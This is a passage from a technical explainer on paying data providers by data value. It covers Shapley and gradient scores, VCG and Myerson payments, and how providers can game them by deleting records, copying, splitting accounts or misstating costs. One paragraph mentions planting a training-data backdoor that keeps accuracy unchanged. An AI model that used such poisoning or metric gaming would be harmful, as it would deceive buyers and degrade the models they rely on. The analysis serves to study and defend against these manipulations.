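The faults a method can detect depend on its metric. Jiang and colleagues also tested volume-based Shapley, which scores data by its diversity and ignores the labels, and it was no better than random in any of their four tests. LAVA's default distance is sensitive to the inputs, which probably explains why Wibiral and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.33 for noisy inputs but 0.10 for wrong labels. Neither F1 score measures the overall quality of LAVA's values.

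An example's value shifts more or less depending on how much the rest of the data changes. Zhou and colleagues valued 90% of a dataset, added the remaining 10% and valued the original examples again. On two datasets, the average value changed little, by less than 0.05 on a normalised scale, and the variance changed by less than 0.01. These figures describe all the values together, so the ranking of individual examples may still have changed.

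A larger change in the other data can completely alter a provider's value. Under the large-market formula of Tamine and colleagues, a hospital with excellent records receives only about an equal share if all the other hospitals' records are equally excellent, but it could earn far more if their data was poor.

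## Why does neither kind of score guarantee truthful reporting?

A provider paid according to the value of its data can influence that value in three ways. It can change the data by deleting, relabelling or inventing patient records. It can register one hospital under several names so that the valuator counts it as several players. And where the buyer weighs what data costs against what it adds, the provider can misstate its cost of collecting and sharing the data, which nobody else can observe.

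Most papers study one kind of strategic behavior and assume the others don't occur. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* assumes that the buyer can verify identities, so each provider submits one dataset and gets one payment. Sim and colleagues assume the same. Fan and colleagues study only costs and assume the data is genuine.

### What "truthful" means

A payment rule is truthful if no misreport raises a provider's expected earnings, given what the provider knows. It is strictly truthful if every misreport lowers them. A flat fee of $1,000 per hospital is truthful but not strictly truthful. No lie earns a hospital more, but a hospital that finds it easier to send invented records can do so and still collect the full fee.

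The requirement that every misreport lead to a loss needs some qualification when the report is a dataset. Sim and colleagues require a loss only for datasets that would lead to a different model. If a model uses only the number of patients and their average blood pressure, readings of 120 and 140 produce the same model as two readings of 130, so any payment based on the model is the same for both. Sim and colleagues also count a dataset as honest if the provider has corrected its outliers, because they define the true dataset as the one that fully captures what the provider knows.

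Truthful rules also differ in what they assume about other providers. Fan and colleagues require honesty to be a provider's best choice whatever the others report, which economists call dominant-strategy truthfulness. The rules for eliciting data in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* and in the work of Sim and colleagues guarantee only that honesty is best if the others are honest. Universal honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no provider gains by being the only one to deviate. Under these weaker rules, if hospital B has flipped some of its labels, hospital A may do better by exaggerating its own data to cancel B's errors than by reporting it as it is.

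### The axioms take the reports as given

The four conditions that define the Shapley value determine how to divide the earnings of a given game. If a hospital misreports its data, it changes the utility function, creating a different game. None of the conditions requires that the hospital be paid at least as much for reporting truthfully as for misreporting.

In the example of three hospitals whose buyer pays $1,000 per point of accuracy above chance, hospital A could delete the records of patients who least resemble those in the validation set. A model trained on A's data alone would then score 26 instead of 20, but the model trained on all three datasets would be no better than before.

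| Training data | Utility, honest data | Utility after A's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 26 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 20 | 26 |
| A and C | 36 | 36 |
| B and C | 36 | 36 |
| A, B and C | 36 | 36 |
| **Shapley values of A, B and C** | 11, 11, 14 | 14, 11, 11 |

Hospital A gains $3,000, all at C's expense, and the buyer gains nothing. Both divisions meet all four axioms, so proving that a division is fair doesn't show whether the reports behind it were honest.

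Choosing another semivalue doesn't help. Every semivalue of hospital A has the form

φ(A) = Σ w(S) × V(S ∪ {A}) − Σ w(S) × V(S)

where S runs over the coalitions without A and the weights w(S) are never negative. A's submission affects only the first sum, so A earns more whenever it raises the scores of the coalitions it belongs to, by whatever means. Sim and colleagues include this among their conditions for fairness. If a provider adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, its payment must not fall. A fair rule therefore passes on whatever incentives the utility function creates, and honesty pays only if the true data gives those coalitions their highest expected scores.

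### Accuracy and proper scoring rules

Training turns a hospital's records into predictions, so a utility function in effect scores forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating its real belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

Suppose that 70% of patients with a given profile have heart disease, and that a hospital's records reflect this. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it falls on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected log score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. The squared error, which the Brier score averages, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with disease counted as 1 and no disease as 0.

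| Predicted probability of disease | Expected accuracy | Expected log score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.7 wrong, 0.3 right | −0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.51 | 0.7 right | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 right | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 right | −1.39 | 0.29 |

The log score and the squared error are both best when the forecast is 0.7. Accuracy is the same for every forecast above 0.5, so it is proper but not strictly proper. The hospital could relabel nearly all its healthy patients with this profile as sick, and a model trained on the result would be just as accurate for patients with the profile, but useless to a doctor who needs to know whether the risk is 70% or 99%.

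The hospital gets the same accuracy score here whether or not it reports truthfully, so even a small motive, such as hiding diagnoses or spoiling a model that rivals will also use, can lead it to misreport. Sim and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data that makes the model misbehave whenever the pattern appears in an input. A backdoor doesn't lower the accuracy score if the most likely label of each validation example stays the same.

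Replacing accuracy with the log score removes this weakness, and payments based on log-likelihood rely on this. But the guarantee of truthful reporting depends on how the model turns data into probabilities. Sim and colleagues prove it for Bayesian models, which start from a stated prior belief about the parameters and update it by the rules of probability. Their proof doesn't cover models trained by minimising a loss, such as ordinary neural networks. The guarantee also requires that the provider doesn't know the validation set.

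### A known or biased validation set

A strictly proper score rewards a forecaster's real belief only while the outcome is uncertain. A hospital that has seen the validation set knows which patients are sick, and the log score reaches its maximum of 0 when the model gives probability 1 to every true diagnosis. The hospital's best submission is then whatever data trains the model to reproduce those labels, and its real patient records are useful only if they help with that.

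A provider can also gain without inventing data. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when someone only deletes data. The images had a feature that was irrelevant to the label, such as the background colour of a handwritten digit, and its distribution differed between the test set and the small training sets of 80 to 480 images. One method removed mislabelled images. The other removed images until the mix of backgrounds, corruptions or styles matched the test set. Both methods deleted the same number of images.

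| Task | Irrelevant feature | Accuracy gain from removing wrong labels | Accuracy gain from matching the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 or 1 | Background colour | 0.31 points | 0.54 points |
| Aeroplane or car | Type of image corruption | 7.29 points | 0.82 points |
| Cat or dog | Artistic style | 2.74 points | 1.00 point |

Deleting records to match the test set raised accuracy in all three tasks, and on the digits it helped more than removing errors did. Yet these deletions cannot add information. By a theorem of David Blackwell, a learner that makes the best possible use of its data does at least as well, on average, with the full dataset as with one trimmed by someone who learned nothing new about the task. The gains arise because real learners use data imperfectly. A buyer who received the full dataset could make the same deletions itself, but it can't restore records that the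 seller withheld. Chen and colleagues' own score, an estimate of the mutual information between the training and test data, fell in all three tasks after these deletions.

If the test set represents everything the buyer will use the model for, the buyer may not mind. The harm comes when the model is used for something else, and Chen and colleagues' evidence for that harm is weak. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each of three sets of examples to predict which of two answers people prefer. The most repetitive set gave the highest accuracy on test data from the same source, 92.6%, and the lowest on preferences collected from Reddit, 57.1%. They describe the Reddit result as a collapse, but the best set reached only 57.6%.

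A provider who knows the formula can still manipulate a score that uses no validation set. Sim and colleagues examine several such scores. Paying by the number of records rewards copying them. So does paying by volume, a measure of how widely the inputs spread, since with two features, submitting every record twice doubles the volume. Volume also ignores the labels, so a hospital could send random diagnoses without lowering its payment. They conclude that a truthful score must depend on something the provider doesn't know, such as a hidden validation set or the other providers' data.

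### Gradient scores

In federated learning, providers keep their records and send the developer only gradients or model updates. Suppose a provider earns the first-order credit that TracIn and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* assign for a training step, η × v · g, where g is now the gradient that the provider submits. If the valuator rejects any gradient longer than c, the credit is highest when g has length c and points exactly along v:

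g* = c × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. This answer doesn't depend on the provider's data, so two hospitals with different patients would submit the same gradient. Without a limit on the length of g, there is no best submission, because doubling g doubles the credit.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the validation gradient was (2, 1), the learning rate was 0.1, and the example with gradient (−1, 1) had a credit of −0.1. A provider that replaced this gradient with one of the same length in the direction of (2, 1) would receive a credit of 0.32. A provider that submitted (60, 30) would receive 15, even though a step that long overshoots the minimum and raises the validation loss from 2.5 to 10.

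The second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley penalizes the overshoot. If (60, 30) is the only gradient in the batch, its second-order credit is −7.5, which is exactly the damage it does. The provider's best submission is then (20, 10), which moves the model to the minimum and earns 2.5. The provider would still derive this gradient from the validation loss instead of from its patients' data. The gradient improves the model on the validation set, but the buyer already has that set and could have taken the same step without paying the provider.

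Providers that submit records have less freedom. In logistic regression, the gradient for a patient with features x and diagnosis y (1 for disease, 0 for none) is (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability of disease. The credit is therefore

η × (p − y) × (v · x)

which grows with the size of the features. The first patient in the heart disease example scored 1 for age and 2 for blood pressure and had the gradient (−0.5, −1) at the start of training. If the validation patient is identical, the dot product is 1.25. If the hospital enters the same patient as 10 and 20, the gradient becomes (−5, −10) and the dot product 12.5.

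Exaggerating features gains a provider less credit later in training. Once the model gives the right diagnosis a probability above 0.5, huge features push its prediction p close to the label y, so p − y shrinks towards zero. But a provider that knows the model's two parameters can choose features whose dot product with them is zero, which keeps p at 0.5 however large the features are. The credit then grows in proportion to the features' size, unless the validation gradient is parallel to the parameters.

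### What clipping, cosines and secrecy repair

Clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, stops a provider from earning unlimited credit. But a provider with a short honest gradient can still lengthen it up to the limit, and any provider can still turn its gradient towards v.

Cosine similarity goes further because it ignores gradient length, which also makes the scores more sensible when everyone is honest. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) used several measures to find the training example most relevant to each prediction of an image classifier, then checked whether that example belonged to the predicted class. It did for 99.6% of predictions with gradient cosines and 70.1% with dot products, which tended to pick examples with very long gradients.

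*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the two scores when a model adapts to them. It rewards the model for writing practice problems that move a second model in the direction of a reference gradient. The dot-product run led early, peaked partway through and then declined, and the cosine run finished two to three percentage points ahead. There was only one run of each, so chance could explain some of the gap.

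Under a cosine score, though, every positive multiple of v earns the maximum of 1, so the provider's best submission still doesn't depend on its data. Cosine scores also don't reflect quantity, since one record that points along v scores as well as a thousand. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of music generators, distinguishes two reasons a training example might score highly for many outputs at once: its gradient may be long, or it may align with a direction that the outputs' gradients share. Using cosines removes only the first. A provider that found a shared direction could score well without knowing which outputs the valuator would test.

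If the validation set is secret, the provider has to guess the validation gradient v, but because the score is linear, it only needs to guess the average. If it expects that average to be m, its expected credit is η × m · g, so it can use m in place of v. Even a provider that expects the validation patients to resemble its own has a reason to edit its data. Suppose a hospital's three records have gradients (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and it expects the validation gradient to equal their average, (1, 0.67). The dot products are 3, 1.67 and −0.33. Deleting the third record raises the expected total from 4.33 to 4.67, even if no other provider has a patient of that kind. Sim and colleagues note the same problem in a reward based on gradient cosines, which a provider can raise by submitting only the most common class and withholding rare cases that nobody else has.

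Hiding the validation set encourages truthful reporting under the log score, because a provider's expected score is highest when it reports its real belief. A dot product has no such maximum, so hiding the validation set only makes the provider's manipulation less precise.

The guess may need very little information. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four lettered options and structured output. It then compared the gradients of the resulting 35 datasets in eight language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for noise, the gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format, and about 0 for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format.

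Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in LESS, a method that uses gradient cosines to choose fine-tuning data. When the target was a multiple-choice exam, LESS selected examples with lettered answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool, although the pool contained no data from that exam. A seller that knows only that the buyer tests with multiple-choice questions could probably raise its score by reformatting its existing data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often does improve benchmark results, so the buyer may benefit, but it would be paying for a conversion it could have done itself.

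Some proposed markets for gradients also filter out submissions that differ too much from a reference gradient or from the other submissions. In *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025) simulated such markets with 12 ways of combining gradients. They found that filters often rejected honest sellers with unusual data while paying colluding sellers whose submissions conformed.

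### Misstated costs

Even if nobody could alter their data, sellers could still misreport what it costs them to share it. Fan and colleagues examine whether sellers paid according to their data's value would report these costs honestly in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, which also circulates as *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* In their model, each seller reports a cost, and the market takes from each seller the amount of data that maximises the buyer's gain minus the reported costs.

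Suppose that x units of data are worth 12x − x²/2 thousand dollars to a buyer. Two sellers hold interchangeable data, and supplying w units costs each of them c × w² thousand dollars, where c is 1 for both. If both report c honestly, the buyer takes 3 units from each, which are worth 54 in total. Without seller 1, it would take 4 units from seller 2, worth 40. Seller 1's leave-one-out payment is therefore 14, and its profit is 14 − 9 = 5.

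The table shows what happens if seller 1 overstates its cost while seller 2 reports its cost truthfully. The last column gives seller 1's profit under the VCG payment described below.

| Seller 1's reported c | Units from seller 1 | Units from seller 2 | Buyer's gain | Leave-one-out payment | Profit | Profit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
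| 1.5 | 2.18 | 3.27 | 50.6 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 48.5 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Seller 1 does best under leave-one-out by reporting 1.5. The buyer then takes less data from seller 1, which lowers seller 1's costs, and makes up part of the difference with seller 2's data. But the leave-one-out payment credits seller 1 with the buyer's whole gain above 40, including the part that comes from seller 2's extra data, and does not subtract what that data cost seller 2.

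Shapley payments also give sellers a reason to misreport their costs, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. In this example, seller 1 does slightly better by understating its cost, at about 0.9. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, a buyer estimates an average using data from three sellers. For the seller with a true cost factor of 5, the most profitable report is 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under Shapley. By their calculation, the Shapley misreport raises the market's total cost, meaning the buyer's error plus the sellers' costs, by about 8%.

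Two classic payment rules remove the incentive to misreport. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment gives a seller the amount by which its presence benefits everyone else, counting the buyer's gain minus the other sellers' costs. With honest reports, the others get 54 − 9 = 45 when seller 1 takes part and 40 − 16 = 24 when it doesn't, so seller 1 receives 21. After its own cost of 9, its profit is 12, which is what it adds to the market as a whole. Seller 1's profit always equals the market's total benefit minus a fixed amount, so it does best when the buyer chooses the quantities that maximize that benefit, which the buyer does when it knows seller 1's true cost.

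The Myerson payment, named after the economist Roger Myerson, starts from how much the buyer would take at each possible report. Write f(u) for the squared quantity that the buyer takes from a seller who reports a cost factor of u. A seller who reports r receives

r × f(r) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral running from r to infinity

In the example, f(u) = 144/(3u + 1)². An honest seller 1 gets 9 to cover its cost plus 12 from the integral, for a total of 21 again. If it reports a cost of 1.5 instead, it gains 0.5 × 4.76 = 2.38 because the rule covers more than its real cost, but the integral shrinks by 3.27. Overstating always loses as long as a higher reported cost never leads the buyer to take more, which Fan and colleagues prove for their market.

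The Myerson payment is provably the smallest truthful payment under which no seller makes a loss. It equals the VCG payment if the buyer can choose any quantities, but the VCG payment can be higher under constraints, such as when the sellers' shares of a training mix must add up to 100%. Both rules take a lot of computation for large models. To calculate VCG payments, the buyer must find the best training mix again without each seller in turn. To calculate the Myerson integral, the buyer must find the best mix for a range of possible costs.

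The honesty guarantee holds whatever the other sellers report, but it assumes that each seller's only private information is a single cost and that everyone knows how much each amount of data is worth to the buyer. The buyer must also be able to afford the payments. Fan and colleagues show that it can if the data has diminishing returns. If the datasets are complementary, the payments can total more than the data is worth. Suppose two hospitals' records are worth $36,000 together and nothing apart, and sharing them costs nothing. Each hospital's records add the full $36,000 to the other's, so VCG would pay each hospital $36,000, or $72,000 in total. Fan and colleagues leave open whether another way of charging buyers could solve this.

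If the data's worth to the buyer is private as well, getting both sides to report honestly can require an outside subsidy. Suppose the data is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4. To make both report honestly, the VCG payment rule charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10, so someone else has to supply the missing 6. Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can make both sides honest, leave neither worse off, avoid outside subsidies and always arrange the best trades. A rule that meets only the first three conditions may block almost all worthwhile trade.

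Neither payment involves checking the data itself. VCG bases payment on the buyer's measured gain, so if a hospital can raise that measurement by deleting the records of patients who don't resemble the validation set, it gets paid for the increase as if it were real.

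## How much can a provider gain by copying, splitting or altering its data?

Copying is the easiest manipulation because it requires no knowledge of the model or the validation set. Suppose two sellers hold identical data that is worth 1 to the buyer. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. If one seller opens a second account and submits the data again, each of the three accounts gets 1/3. The copier then collects 2/3 and the honest seller's income falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the buyer gets nothing new. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to argue that goods anyone can copy for free need a different notion of fairness.

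Hospital A could do the same. Its records are interchangeable with B's and complement C's, and it earns 11 of the 36 points if it registers once. If it registers twice, its two accounts earn 7.17 points each, or 14.33 in total. At $1,000 per point, the second registration earns A another $3,333. B drops from 11 points to 7.17, and C rises from 14 to 14.5. A gains because, in each joining order, the credit goes to whichever of the interchangeable accounts joins first. A joins before B in half of the orders if it has one account, and in two-thirds of them if it has two. With ten accounts, A would earn 18.6 points.

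### When copying pays

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that copying never lowers a provider's total Shapley payment if the data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. Diminishing returns, or submodularity, means that a provider never adds more to a coalition than it adds to a smaller coalition inside it. As the provider adds copies, its payment rises towards the utility its data has on its own, which is 20 points for hospital A.

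Let z(c) be the average value that the provider's data adds to coalitions of c other providers. A copy adds value only to coalitions that lack the other copies, so copying changes the weights but not z(c). Han and colleagues give an example with three providers in which z(0) = 3, z(1) = 2 and z(2) = 1. The Shapley value weights the three sizes equally, giving the provider 2. After one copy, the combined weights of the provider's two accounts are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, giving it 7/3. Copying moves weight towards small coalitions, where data with diminishing returns adds the most.

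The table extends the example to more copies and other rules. Each entry is the total payment to all of the copier's accounts.

| Copies added | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out | Robust Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Without limit | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. When a provider copies its data into a second account, the copy is present in half of the coalitions the original could join, and the original adds nothing to those. Each account therefore gets half the original value, which leaves the provider's total unchanged. Each further copy lowers the total. The leave-one-out value of both accounts falls to zero at the first copy, because removing either one leaves the same data in the other.

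Han and colleagues propose Robust Shapley, which reduces the Shapley weights on coalitions smaller than about half of the other players, so a provider always loses money by copying. But the rule pays out less than the full utility even when everyone is honest. In the example, the provider gets 1.5 instead of 2.

The Banzhaf value no longer protects against copying if the buyer scales the values to pay out a fixed sum. In the example with two identical sellers, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. After one seller makes a copy, each of the three accounts has 1/4, so the copier has 1/2 in total and the honest seller has 1/4. If the buyer scales the total back up to 1, the copier gets 2/3, the same as under Shapley. Any rule that treats identical accounts alike and spends the whole budget must give this result. For hospital A, copying would raise the scaled Banzhaf payment from $11,040 to about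 $12,740.

Han and colleagues tested the rules with neural networks on forest-cover records and two sets of photographs, with three to five honest sellers and one copier. The average marginal contribution fell as coalitions grew, which fits the assumption of diminishing returns. Under Shapley, the copier's share of the payments rose with each copy. The Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values resisted copying, while leave-one-out varied too much with the randomness of training to be useful. Slightly altering the copies earns the copier little more than exact copying. If an altered copy adds at most ε to any coalition that already has another copy, then altering k copies earns at most (k + 1) × ε more.

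Copying can also reduce a provider's total share. Suppose hospital A has only patients with heart disease and hospital B has only healthy ones, so a classifier trained on both datasets is worth 1 and a classifier trained on either alone is worth 0. Each hospital gets 1/2. If A registers a copy of its data under a second account, B becomes the only indispensable player and gets 2/3, while A's two accounts share 1/3. Copying increases a provider's share when its data overlaps with other providers' data, because the copier then competes with them for the same credit.

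A provider can raise its gradient score by copying its own data, even without a second account. Under TracIn with saved checkpoints, a hospital that submits every patient record twice roughly doubles its credit, and the second-order correction in In-Run Data Shapley reduces this gain only slightly. A valuator can easily delete exact duplicates before scoring, but near-copies are harder to find.

### Penalties, entry fees and volume

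To deter copying, Agarwal and colleagues reduce a seller's Shapley value according to how similar its data is to everyone else's. For example, the market could halve a seller's value for every other identical dataset on sale. The copier in the two-seller example would then earn 1/6 in total, less than the 1/4 it would earn honestly. But two honest sellers would earn only 1/4 each, so half the value would go unpaid. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, object to this loss for honest sellers and propose an entry fee instead.

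In one market design, every participant both sells data and buys a model. It submits training data and a validation task, and pays a fee proportional to the gap between its own model's accuracy and 100%. The market trains a joint model, refunds the fee for any part of the gap that remains, and divides the rest of the money by Shapley value. A coalition's utility is its joint model's accuracy plus the improvement that model brings each member. A participant that copies its data across several accounts must pay the fee for each one.

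In one of their experiments, an honest party had images of the digits 0 and 8, a copier had 2 and 8, and the task was to recognise all three digits. To simplify, suppose that a model recognises exactly the digits in its training data and that full accuracy costs $900, so each party pays $300 for the digit it lacks. The joint model recognises all three digits, the $600 pool is split equally, and both parties break even. If the copier registers twice, it pays $600 and the pool grows to $900. The honest party's share stays at half, so it gets $450 and gains $150. The copier also gets $450, so it loses $150.

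Most of this protection comes from the fee. With plain accuracy as the utility function, the copier's share of the pool would rise from 1/2 to 5/9, or $500, but it would have paid $600 in fees. In the experiment, where the copier had up to four extra accounts, its combined share kept rising with plain accuracy and stayed level with the honest party's share with the new function.

The fee works only if every seller also wants the model. A hospital that only wants to sell its records has no validation task, so it has no gap to pay for. The proof of robustness also assumes supermodular data, meaning that a dataset adds more when more data is already present, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Under that assumption copying would hardly be a problem anyway, because reversing the inequality in Han and colleagues' proof shows that one extra copy cannot raise an ordinary Shapley payment.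 Ohrimenko and colleagues note that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the digits example supports them, because the two parties' data overlaps.

The market can also pay for the variety of the inputs, measured by their volume, instead of for model performance. Sim and colleagues showed that plain volume rewards copying, but *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a 2021 version by Xu, Wu and colleagues as resistant to copies by construction. That version does not address paraphrased data or sellers who split their data between accounts. Volume scores also ignore labels, so a buyer who adopts one to guard against copying may pay for data that does not improve the model.

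### Splitting one dataset between several accounts

Unlike copying, splitting gains a provider the most when the data is complementary. Burnat and Davidson consider two providers, A and B, whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. A then divides its data between two accounts, and the model is worth something only if it has both halves and B's data. The three accounts are equally indispensable, so each gets 1/3, and A collects 2/3 without having added any data. This could happen if A owns two rare classes that are useful only together.

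From this example they derive the theorem that no payment rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and ensure that no provider gains by using several accounts. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay A 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, so A gains by splitting. The result holds even if adding data never lowers a coalition's value and every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. To protect against splitting, a valuator must either stop treating each account as a player or stop paying exact Shapley values.

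If n providers are all indispensable and one of them splits into k accounts, its Shapley payment rises by a factor of

n × k / (n + k − 1)

With ten providers, one that splits into three accounts raises its share from 10% to 25%. Splitting has different effects under the rules that resist copying. In the two-provider example, the total unscaled Banzhaf value of A's accounts is k/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 with one or two accounts and 3/8 with three. Leave-one-out ignores copies but rewards splitting the most in this example, because it gives every indispensable account the full value of 1. A can therefore double or triple its payment by using two or three accounts.

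A fee for each account limits splitting, because each extra account adds less than the one before. Suppose the ten providers share $100,000. A second account earns one of them an extra $8,182 and a third another $6,818, so a fee of $8,200 per account would make splitting unprofitable. The buyer would have to set this fee without knowing how complementary the data is, and it would take a larger share of small providers' earnings. Checking providers' identities would work better where it is possible.

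Complementary data isn't necessary for splitting to pay. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, studied providers whose records all come from the same population, and called splitting a "shell company attack". If U(s) is the expected utility of s records, splitting a dataset in two raises its expected total payment whenever

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

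This condition holds if each extra record helps less than the last and these drops in benefit get smaller as records are added. A learning curve that rises steeply and then levels off has roughly this shape.

For example, suppose two hospitals each hold two batches of records. A classifier scores 20 points above chance when trained on one batch, 30 on two, 35 on three and 37.5 on all four. The hospitals contribute equally, so each gets 18.75. If the first hospital registers each batch under a different name, it gets 10 for each name, or 20 in total, and the second hospital drops to 17.5. The gain is only about 7%, far below the gain from splitting indispensable data, but the hospital can get it without knowing anything about its rivals.

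### Valuing records instead of accounts

Lee and colleagues solve this by making records the players and paying each provider the sum of its records' Shapley values, a method they call the Faithful Group Shapley Value. In the example, each of the four batches is worth 9.375, so the first hospital earns 18.75 no matter how many names it uses.

They prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of the four Shapley conditions and a fifth, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other records are grouped. Suppose that each record outside group G forms its own group. By faithfulness, each of these records is worth the same as it would be if G's records were also separate, which is its ordinary Shapley value. By efficiency, G gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its own records' Shapley values. By faithfulness again, G's value stays the same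 however the records outside G are grouped.

This rule takes more computation than treating each provider as one player. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by writing the value of a group with m of the n records as

(m / n) × total utility + Σ T(s), over coalition sizes s from 1 to n − 1

The first term is the group's share by number of records. Each T(s) adjusts that share for quality, and for large s the valuator can estimate T(s) by swapping a single record. It trains one model on a random coalition plus one of the group's records, trains another on the same coalition plus an outsider's record, and compares the scores. Under some stability assumptions, and for a group that makes up a fixed share of the data, the number of models needed grows only slightly faster than n. Estimating every record's value separately and adding them up takes on the order of n² models for the same precision.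 Even the smaller number of models requires heavy computation for a large neural network.

Paying by record protects against providers splitting their data between accounts but makes copying easier. Suppose all the records on sale are identical and together worth 1, however many there are. If two providers submit one record each, each gets 1/2. If one of them instead submits 99 copies of its record, it gets 0.99 without needing a second account. A provider can also choose what counts as a record, for instance by cutting one long article into several documents, so it can still gain by splitting individual records.

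### Treating linked accounts as one player

Burnat and Davidson try to deal with copies and splits together by deciding which submissions really belong together before computing any values. Their method, the quotient semivalue, has four steps:

1. Look for evidence that submissions are the same thing, such as matching files, very similar content or a shared source, and link them.
2. Put everything connected by links into one cluster, and reduce its copies to a single representative.
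3. Compute the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
4. Divide each cluster's value among the accounts in it.

Burnat and Davidson prove, for every semivalue, that a manipulation does not change a provider's total payment if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and the provider's accounts together receive the same share of each cluster as before. When the evidence is imperfect, they bound the gain by the value that moves into new clusters, the change in the value of the old ones, the extra share the provider gets within clusters, and the error in estimating the values.

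They tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight providers of 60 examples each. The table shows one provider's total payment after a manipulation, divided by its payment when honest, so 1 means no gain. The similarity links connect examples whose features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

| Manipulation | Shapley by account | Unscaled Banzhaf by account | Quotient Shapley, similarity links | Quotient Shapley, true owners known |
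|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies on two accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies on two accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Similarity links cut the payment for copying from 1.74 to 0.96 times the honest payment. They did not reduce the gain from splitting, because the three accounts held different examples. With identifiers that record each example's source, splitting still earned 1.61 times the honest payment. To stop a split with no duplicated examples, a valuator needs evidence about the provider, such as verified identities, linked accounts or licence records. Without these defences, splitting earned 1.60 times the honest payment, less than the 2.4 times that the formula gives for eight indispensable providers, because these providers' data partly overlapped.

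Linking the wrong examples can be worse than linking none. At a looser threshold of 0.85, the method linked examples from unrelated providers, and the provider who split its data gained 1.84, compared with 1.60 with no defence. This happens because the last step divides each cluster's value equally among accounts. If a cluster contains one honest provider and one manipulator, the manipulator can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening another account, as in the two-seller example.

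In another test, Burnat and Davidson started with accounts correctly linked to their owners and added random errors. With no defence, the provider's near-copies earned 1.71 times its honest payment. This rose to 2.46 times when 40% of the pairs of accounts with different owners were wrongly linked, but was only 1.13 times when 40% of the correct links were missing. Dividing a cluster's value according to how many distinct examples each account contributed, instead of equally, cut the gain from near-copies from 1.80 to 1.38 with 20% wrong links. But this division needs a rule for who owns an example that several accounts submitted. Ownership can't be determined from the data, because two accounts with identical data look the same whether they belong to one person or two.

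The right threshold also varies with the kind of data. Burnat and Davidson represented texts and photographs as feature vectors from pretrained neural networks and made near-copies by adding noise to the vectors. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 removed the gain, but at 0.95 the near-copies went undetected and the gain was still 1.78. For CIFAR-10 photographs, a threshold of 0.90 or more worked. The photographs' vectors were about 28 times as long as the texts', so the same amount of noise barely changed their direction.

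They propose choosing the threshold in advance from the similarities within the data, and they tested this rule on photographs not used to develop it. The rule predicted that thresholds of 0.78 or higher would work, and 0.80 did. However, plain Shapley values also showed no gain from near-copies on these photographs, so the test shows only that a good threshold does no harm. Each provider held one class of photograph, so its data hardly overlapped with anyone else's. This is probably why near-copies gained nothing, since they could not take credit from other providers.

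Burnat and Davidson tested payments but did not evaluate the final model. If the buyer trains it on the raw submissions, the copies still give the copier's examples extra influence. The method also treats an original and a derivative as one unit, although a translation or an annotated version may deserve separate payment. For that case, they point to the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, a 2026 proposal that uses a record of which data came from which. The proposal relies on that record being true, and a provider paid for originals has a reason to falsify it.

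### Altering the data

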